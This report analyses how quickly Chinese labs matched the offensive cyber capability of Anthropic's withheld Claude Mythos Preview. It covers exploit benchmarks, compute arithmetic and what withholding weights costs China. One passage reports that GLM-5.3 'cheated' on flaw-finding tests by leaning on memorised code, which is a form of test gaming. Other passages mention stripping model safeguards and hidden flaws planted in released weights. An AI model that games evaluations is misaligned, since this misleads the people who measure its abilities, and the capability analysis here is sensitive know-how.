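Chinese developers could usually collect answers from the American models they were trying to match, though some needed fraudulent accounts to do so. Claude Mythos Preview was much harder to access. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*) and gave it only to selected partners. The time Chinese labs took to match it is the closest thing to a direct test of how much withholding a model delays competitors.

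### Why Anthropic restricted access

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program misbehave. The most serious exploits let the attacker run any code on the target machine, which is called arbitrary code execution. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability before long, so it set up Project Glasswing to let companies such as Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's AWS look for flaws in their software first.

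Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many security tests. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), largely agrees with Anthropic about exploits. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one scale and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the estimate ranges from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks the skeptics saw little difference partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to it, and partly because they used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. It is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that.

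### Comparable models that customers could buy

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI later tested both models with some of their safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits, scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On a set of 285 security puzzles, GPT-5.5 did at least as well, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. But the public version of GPT-5.5 has all its safeguards on, so ordinary customers cannot use its full hacking ability.

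Approved customers could use more permissive models. On June 23, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had loosened the restrictions on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized model. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released two weeks earlier as the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both companies require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploits. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China, but if US agencies are right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, Chinese labs were collecting answers from Claude Fable 5 by July.

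This access weakens the test. From late April, a Chinese lab with a working account could learn a lot about programming from an American model nearly as strong as Mythos Preview. It would have had more trouble getting worked examples of exploits, because the safeguards block them. So the episode is reasonably good evidence about how fast a rival can reproduce exploit writing without learning from an American model, but poor evidence about Mythos Preview's other abilities.

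### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to write the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the average share of 16 milestones the model reaches per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, or about nine milestones per flaw.

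ExploitBench gives the model the flaw to exploit. A real attack on a company has many more stages, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests these with a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and a complete attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There are no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success shows only that the model could attack a small, poorly protected company.

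| Model | Release in 2026 | ExploitBench score (%) | Average step reached in The Last Ones | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, partners only | 57.2 | – | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 40.7 | – | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21.4 | 11 | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4 | – | Z.ai |

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was well behind Mythos Preview but not far behind the American models of the previous winter. CAISI judged it similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. It was somewhat closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall, where it lagged by six months.

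UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached nearly the same result. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that require more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute based its estimate of four to seven months on these two results, so the estimate covers only hacking. Its earlier range of six to ten months came from internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

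The narrower range is good evidence that Chinese labs had caught up somewhat in this field, although UK AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The range is weak evidence about whether Chinese labs could match Mythos Preview, because by June their models had reached only the levels American models reached in November and February, before the big jump in April. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

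Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the American frontier. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Its score of 32% came entirely from the lower milestones. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

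Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, though. The two best American models managed it six and seven times out of ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a model that succeeds every time, and Chinese models are cheap to run. UK AISI put the cost of one full-length attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. Repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, however, and on the full exploits Kimi K3 never did. (These tests don't cover Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro.)

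In July, withholding seemed to be working, because the top Chinese model on Epoch AI's general index still lacked the capability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

### GLM-5.3 and the claim that it matched Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score and close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scores come from different testers, and small differences in setup can matter. UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% in July, whereas CAISI alone had given it 21.4%. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Mythos Preview.

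Z.ai also reported 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of about 1,500 old software flaws and checks whether it can write code that triggers a crash. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the benchmark's maximum possible score, so Z.ai's narrow lead is weak evidence that its model is better.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company kept the same base model and attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and new artificial training environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that the model practiced security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai therefore did not need a new pretraining run, the part of the work that export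 controls make hardest. It also had less need for answers from American models, because software can check whether an exploit works and reward the model accordingly.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and released them around the end of August. That was a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. (The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American firms need a license to export to it.)

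On September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Alarming results from a Chinese model support Anthropic's case for tighter controls on China, but the company gains nothing commercially by announcing that a free model nearly equals its restricted one.

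In its own assessment, published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. AsiaOne reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared, so this estimate is compatible with Anthropic's. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's claim of a large jump is therefore well supported.

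GLM-5.3 compares less well on broader tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's security index. That would make it about as good as the American models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as completing 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 completed at most 23% of its runs. Its true rate is probably a good deal lower, because reaching 23% would require it to succeed on every run of the three scenarios it solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later completed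 nine of ten scenarios in a similar test.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed, which won't help it with a program it has never seen. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so the finding casts doubt on such tests in general more than on GLM-5.3's rank.

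The results are consistent if GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview at writing exploits but not at carrying out long attacks. The lag was between four and five months for exploits and longer for hacking as a whole, where GLM-5.3 may still be behind.

Even so, Z.ai was much faster than the earlier trend suggested. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the American trend, and Chinese labs had been four to seven months behind American models. At that pace, a Chinese lab would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027, but Z.ai came close on exploits in August 2026. The estimate of Mythos Preview's seven-month lead has a large margin of error, but the comparison suggests that Chinese labs can close a sudden American lead in one skill faster than the earlier trend would predict.

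### One field compared with the overall index

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China concluded in November that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's four-month estimate supports that conclusion, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months does not. Both estimates cover only cybersecurity, and Mythos Preview was also strong in other areas. In CAISI's tests, it had the best score on PortBench, the unpublished software test, with 80.1%, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 improved at programming too, but nothing so far suggests that it equals Mythos Preview in all areas.

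The ranking of the Chinese models also depends on the skill being tested. Kimi K3 led them on Epoch AI's general index in September, but GLM-5.3 was far better at exploits. A lab that concentrates on one skill can evidently get close to the frontier in it within a few months, without catching up in general. That might be enough for a government interested mainly in hacking. Progress would probably be slower in skills that software can't grade, such as judging intelligence reports or planning a campaign.

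### What defenders did with the delay

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use that time, and Anthropic backed it with up to $100 million in model usage credits. Fasano and colleagues say the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Public records show signs of this work. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organizations and found 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Mozilla compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers, though it said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

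Much of this may be due to spending rather than the model. A company that suddenly searches all its code with any good model will find many flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in searching were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. Both are useful because people still have to check each report.

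The partners could have done a good part of this search with GPT-5.5, but restricting Mythos Preview kept the model best at writing exploits away from attackers during the search. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had them on the same day as defenders. Instead, defenders had nearly five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at exploits and remove its safeguards. The House Committee on Homeland Security says removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

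Nearly five months is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but much too short for hospital and factory equipment that owners seldom update. Project Glasswing's figures count flaws found rather than flaws repaired on users' machines, so they overstate how much safer people became by August.

The delay was also shorter for China than for the general public, because Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with Chinese universities and security companies, including Qi An Xin and a Tencent laboratory, before launching it. ChinaTechNews reports that the trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Windows, macOS and Android. Z.ai published its count on a disclosure site and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But a state with the same access could have found flaws before the weights were public and kept some of them for its own use.

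Restricting access put defenders outside the program at a disadvantage, which Z.ai used in its marketing. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not just a few closed-model companies. A recent breach involving OpenAI's models gives this argument some support. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because safeguards on American frontier models kept them from helping.

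Some attackers have used models weaker than Mythos Preview. In late September and early October, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Committee on Homeland Security, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Withholding the strongest American model does not prevent attacks that hackers can already carry out with weaker ones.

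## What the Chinese labs had, and which other powers have it

Z.ai took less than five months to nearly match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have matched general American models after similar delays. A country such as Russia or India can expect the same only if it has what these companies had. All four had large clusters of chips, engineers who could pretrain a big model, and owners or investors willing to pay for failed experiments. They also had resources available almost anywhere, such as published methods and the outputs of American models.

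### How much computing the models took

The table gives Epoch AI's training compute estimates, Epoch's reliability label for each estimate, and each model's ECI score as of August 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Reliability | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 |
| Falcon-180B (UAE) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Confident | 111.4 |
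| Mistral Large 2 (France) | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 127.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133.0 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.1 |
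| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 |

(An Epoch AI table from the previous winter has 3.4 × 10^24 for V3.)

None of the Chinese models in the table took as much compute as GPT-4, which is years older than most of them. Four months after Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking came within about a point of its score with less than a hundredth of the estimated compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 took about twelve times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking.

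The French and Emirati models show that a large training run doesn't guarantee a good model. Falcon-180B used slightly more compute than V3 and scored 22 points lower. Methods improved a lot in the 15 months between them, but Meta's Llama 2 also beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, and it came out two months before Falcon did. Mistral Large 2 used six times as much compute as V3 and scored more than five points lower, though it was only five months older. So the size of their training runs didn't hold back the UAE or France in 2023 and 2024.

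The same is true within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic held all of the top ten places on the ECI in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Models*. Google held none, although it has far more computing power than any Chinese company.

### Why following costs less than leading

Epoch AI's essay on labs with little computing power reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A lab with much less to spend can try to use each chip more efficiently, copy methods that others have shown to work, or train on a stronger model's answers. Any of these approaches can improve its models, but an approach closes the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. Doubling both labs' efficiency, for example, would leave a tenfold difference in computing power unchanged.

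Using chips more efficiently probably doesn't give the follower a lasting advantage. Scarcity encourages it to take risks, and a failed experiment wastes less computing power when the training run is small. But finding new methods also takes computing power, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind all these models, save more computing power as training runs get larger, so they help the richest labs most. The leaders can also learn from what DeepSeek publishes.

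Labs that copy proven methods avoid repeating other people's failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. R1 followed o1 even faster, and Epoch AI roughly guesses that it took a tenth as much computing. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade a lab to devote its chips to it.

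Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. That objection is weaker for post-training, the only stage Z.ai needed for GLM-5.3. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which is better evidence that copying has limits. Epoch AI estimated this by comparing each company's reported spending with the models it released about a quarter later.

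Distillation is the one way of reducing computing that clearly favors labs that are behind, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the computing needed several-fold. The reduction is much larger for a narrow skill such as contest mathematics than for broad ability. It also shrinks when the model being trained is too small. For example, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its answers solved 55.5%.

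A rough calculation shows how a tenfold shortage can produce a lag of only months. Call a lab's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods its effective compute. Suppose that methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, that each lab's computing power grows 3.3-fold, like the world's stock, and that everyone learns new methods at once. The leader's effective compute then grows about 13-fold a year. If the follower has less effective compute by a factor of g, its lag in years is

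lag = ln(g) / ln(13)

For g = 10, the lag is about 11 months. If distillation cuts the computing power the follower needs by a factor of four, g falls to 2.5 and the lag to just over four months. The measured Chinese lag of about six months is between the two. By the same formula, a country with a hundredth of the leader's computing power and no distillation would be a little under two years behind.

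The formula also shows why a follower can stay close without taking the lead. The lag reaches zero only when g falls to 1, and distillation helps less as the student model's performance approaches its teacher's. The inputs are guesses, though. The calculation also assumes that the follower's engineers are as good as the leader's, an assumption that evidently did not hold for Falcon.

DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. At Amodei's rate of improvement, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 2.7 over that period. The remaining factor of 2.5 could come from distillation, a more efficient design or an error in the speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute.

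A model that trails overall can still lead in one skill. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that K3 passed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of building web interfaces. The article's conclusion that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead went too far, as K3's overall ECI score shows.

Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too, and it expects little narrowing over the next two or three years. It admits that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning models could make its forecast wrong. Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap may be widening.

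### Researchers, money, electricity and customers

China trains its own AI researchers. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 2025 Hoover Institution study of the people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone home.

DeepSeek's staff may not be typical, since Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. China therefore loses many good researchers but still has enough to staff several strong labs, which few countries could manage. Chinese work received 20.6% of the world's AI citations in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American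 work.

Money is harder to compare, because the figure for private investment in Chinese AI greatly understates what Chinese labs can spend. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Rogelberg. But Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, or more than $17 billion a year, funded from its own business. High-Flyer likewise financed DeepSeek from its trading profits, and Z.ai and MiniMax raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

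Chinese labs also had state support. Investment funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025, and the central government set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI companies. Some local governments also give out vouchers for computing time. State money seems to have mattered more to Z.ai than to DeepSeek, so a government cannot get a lab like DeepSeek simply by ordering that one be built.

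Chinese labs have so far been short of chips rather than electricity. David Fishman, an energy analyst quoted by Rogelberg, said that China's reserve margin, its spare generating capacity relative to demand, has never fallen below 80%. Some American companies, by contrast, currently have chips they lack the power to run. China's spare capacity would matter more if its labs moved to Huawei's chips, because weaker chips generally need more power for the same work.

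Chinese labs also have a very large home market with little American competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so hundreds of millions of people use Chinese ones. This brings in revenue and shows developers what users want. A French or Indian start-up has to compete with ChatGPT for customers even at home.

### France, the UAE, South Korea, India and Russia

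The next table lists prominent models that developers in five other countries say they trained from scratch. Only two of the models have an ECI score.

| Country | Model and release date | ECI | Main shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025); Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 135.3; none | Number of strong labs, protected customers |
| UAE | Falcon-180B (September 2023); K2-V2 (December 2025) | 111.4; none | Home-trained researchers, customers |
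| South Korea | K-EXAONE (December 2025) | None | Experience with large runs, size of market |
| India | Sarvam-105B (February 2026) | None | Capital, researchers who stay |
| Russia | GigaChat 3 Ultra (November 2025) | None | Chips, researchers who stay |

The ECI can rank only models that people have tested on enough benchmarks, so a model without a score isn't necessarily weak. But a missing score does suggest that few people outside the country considered the model important to test. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarizes a talk on the Artificial Analysis index, similarly reports that the United States and China dominate and that France, South Korea and the UAE make notable contributions.

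**France** came closest to matching China. In July 2024, Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5 on the ECI, slightly above the best Chinese model of the time, a Qwen2 model at 125.4, though the margins of error overlap. Mistral's founders had worked at Meta and Google DeepMind, and the company could legally buy any Nvidia chip. France also has plenty of nuclear power.

Chinese labs then moved ahead of Mistral in reasoning models. Mistral released its first, Magistral, nine months after OpenAI previewed o1, more than twice as long as DeepSeek had taken. It trained Magistral with a version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. Mistral Medium 3 roughly matched o1-preview in May 2025, eight months after o1-preview's release. That lag is close to China's average, but DeepSeek's R1 had already scored four points higher in January.

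Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, which is in the same range as the $2.5 billion that Patel and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek's servers and their operation, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. China has half a dozen strong labs, whereas France has only one of this size and loses a year if Mistral chooses the wrong approach.

**The United Arab Emirates** has the opposite mix. It has sovereign wealth, cheap energy and, since November 2025, American permission to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips, though Washington could still stop the supply. It has few customers at home and few citizens to train as researchers, so it hires scientists from abroad. K2 Think, the reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 released in September 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. K2-V2, released a few months later, was the university's attempt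 to train its own base model.

**South Korea** has the most complete set of ingredients after China. Its factories make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia promised in October 2025 to supply it with more than 260,000 chips. It also leads the world in AI patents per person, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2025 the government chose five teams to build models without relying on foreign ones. It dropped the internet company Naver in January 2026, partly because Naver had reused the image-processing part of a Qwen model. LG, whose K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, remained in the competition. Korean companies started training models of this size only recently, and their home market has about 50 million people. South Korea is a good candidate to join China in trailing the American frontier by only months.

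**India** has a huge market and many excellent engineers, but many of the best work for American companies. The government gave the start-up Sarvam access to 4,096 H100s, twice as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Sarvam's first large model, from May 2025, was still a Mistral model that Sarvam had trained further. The company then trained its own 105-billion-parameter model, which it presented in February 2026. India can thus supply enough chips for one good training run. But it has much less money for the hundreds of experiments before that run, and Indian companies can easily buy American or Chinese models instead.

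**Russia** is the hardest case to generalize to from China, because it is a major military power. The United States and its allies cut off most chip exports to it after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and many programmers left. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, still trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and closely follows DeepSeek's design. Yandex, the country's main search company, took the easier route of starting from Qwen's weights for YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025. Russia can train a model about as large as V3, but no common index measures how good that model is.

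China is therefore a poor stand-in for other major powers. It has every ingredient except free access to chips, and it still has a lot of chips. The other five countries have all trained large models, so they have some ability to replicate American models, but the available scores don't show any of them keeping up with the American frontier after mid-2025. The Chinese record supports the claim that a power with China's researchers, companies and money can match American models within months. For the others, a year or two is a more reasonable guess, and it could take longer.

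### Downloading a Chinese model instead

These countries can get something close to an American model without replicating one, because Chinese companies publish their models' weights. When Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, anyone in France could already download R1, which was better. The same applies to Kimi K3 in 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s. A government with one modest cluster can run many copies.

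Such a model is good enough for most purposes. Osmonbekov cites Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, which found that GLM-5.2 and recent Kimi models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. Russia's weakness in chips matters much less if it only has to run and adapt a model someone else trained. It would then trail the American frontier by roughly as much as China does, plus the time it needs to adapt the model.

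This works only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best models, which they don't always do. Qwen3.7-Max set a Chinese record on the ECI in May 2026, but Alibaba sold it only through an API. Epoch AI gave it 153.2 points in August, while Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese open-weight model available when Qwen3.7-Max came out, had 151.4. So far, that difference sets other countries back by a month or two. It would grow if more Chinese companies did what Alibaba did, or if Beijing decided that the best Chinese weights were too valuable to give to India.

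A country that downloads a model also takes on its developer's choices. Chinese models avoid politically sensitive topics, and no one can yet check trillions of weights thoroughly enough to rule out a deliberate hidden flaw. An Indian ministry might accept that risk in a translation tool but not in a military system. Further training could change the model's behavior, but it might not remove a well-hidden flaw.

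These worries help explain why governments still pay for training runs that produce weaker models than the ones they could download. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* calls AI sovereignty a central organizing principle of national policies in 2025. A country that trains its own models keeps engineers who know how to do it, and those engineers would be hard to replace if the Chinese releases stopped. While the releases continue, a country such as India or Russia can get better models from labs in Hangzhou and Beijing than from its own.

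## What withholding US weights costs a major power

China is the only other power whose models have stayed within months of the American frontier. Its record is supposed to support the argument that such a power loses little when American developers keep their weights private, because it will soon have an equal model anyway. Testing this argument requires estimating how much sooner China would have each capability if it could download the weights, and how much that time matters.

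### The cost in months

Suppose an American developer publishes a model's weights on the day it releases the model. A Chinese agency can put them to use after a delay of d months. If the developer withholds the weights, the agency waits L months, the usual lag, for a Chinese model that is just as good. Withholding therefore costs China

cost = L − d

months, or nothing if d is larger than L.

The delay d covers only the extra work that an American model would require compared with a Chinese one. Staff have to learn any new model and connect it to their software, so d excludes that time. With an American model, they would also have to adapt it to their own chips, search it for hidden flaws and train away its refusals. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that China's army, industrial companies and surveillance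 operators all adopted DeepSeek's R1 quickly. An American model would presumably take them somewhat longer. One month is a reasonable guess for d, and three months is a cautious one.

Epoch AI measured China's shortest, average and longest lags from 2023 through 2025 at four, seven and 14 months. With a delay of one month, withholding US weights sets China back three, six and 13 months, respectively. With a delay of three months, it sets China back one, four and 11 months. Today's lag is about six months, so with a delay of one month, withholding sets China back about five months.

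Withholding the models that American companies have actually published would have set China back much less. Epoch AI gives the largest Llama 3.1 model an ECI score of 129.0, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 matched it 58 days later, so withholding Llama 3.1 would have delayed China by about two months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.7 in August 2025, when a Qwen model that scored 144.8 was already available. Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to release, scored 155.2, two points below Kimi K3, which came out almost three weeks earlier. Withholding gpt-oss-120b or Muse Spark 1.2 would not have delayed China.

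How often developers publish weights also matters. If one company published one frontier model, China would gain about five months in that capability, and the gain would disappear once its own models caught up. If American companies published every frontier model on release, China would stay about a month behind indefinitely. Publishing each model six months after release would give China almost nothing at the current lag, but it would give American universities and start-ups models they could run and modify themselves.

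### What the months are worth in capability

The American frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year. A six-month delay is therefore about seven points, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro of December 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026.

ECI points are hard to picture, so it helps to convert the months into the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the model can run unattended. The tasks are mostly self-contained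 problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

According to METR's revised data of January 2026, AI models' time horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Recent progress looks faster. GPT-5, announced in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the model's time horizon was presumably near or above 16 hours. Mythos Preview was announced eight months after GPT-5, so an increase to 16 hours would mean a doubling about every three months.

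If models' time horizon doubles every T months, a delay of m months means working with models whose time horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(m/T). The table uses a delay of one month and both doubling times.

| Lag without the weights | Cost of withholding | ECI points | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 3.5 | 1.6–2 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 7 | 2.6–4 |
| 14 months | 13 months | 15 | 8–20 |

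Withholding US weights currently sets China back about five months, which means the tasks it can handle with its own models are between a third and a half as long as the tasks it could handle with those weights.

These factors depend on the doubling time and not on the exact time horizons, which are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

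A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If American and Chinese models fall short by the same proportion, the factors in the table still hold. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, so the factors may be too large for messy, real-world work.

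How much a five-month lag matters also depends on who uses the models. A team of hackers can switch to a better model in a day, so it benefits from the whole five months. Armies are slower, and *Red Lines* lists old software, untested doctrine and lack of trust as reasons why military adoption lags behind what the models can do. An organization that replaces its software every two years may never notice a five-month difference. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion of DeepSeek V4, Michael Horowitz argues that turning AI into economic or military power takes good-enough models that many organizations can deploy quickly. If he is right, China already has most of what it needs, and American weights would add little except in fields, such as hacking, where the best model has a large advantage.

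### Training on top of the released weights

The calculation so far treats released weights as a finished product. Chinese labs would also use them to build better models, so L − d underestimates how far withholding the weights sets the labs back.

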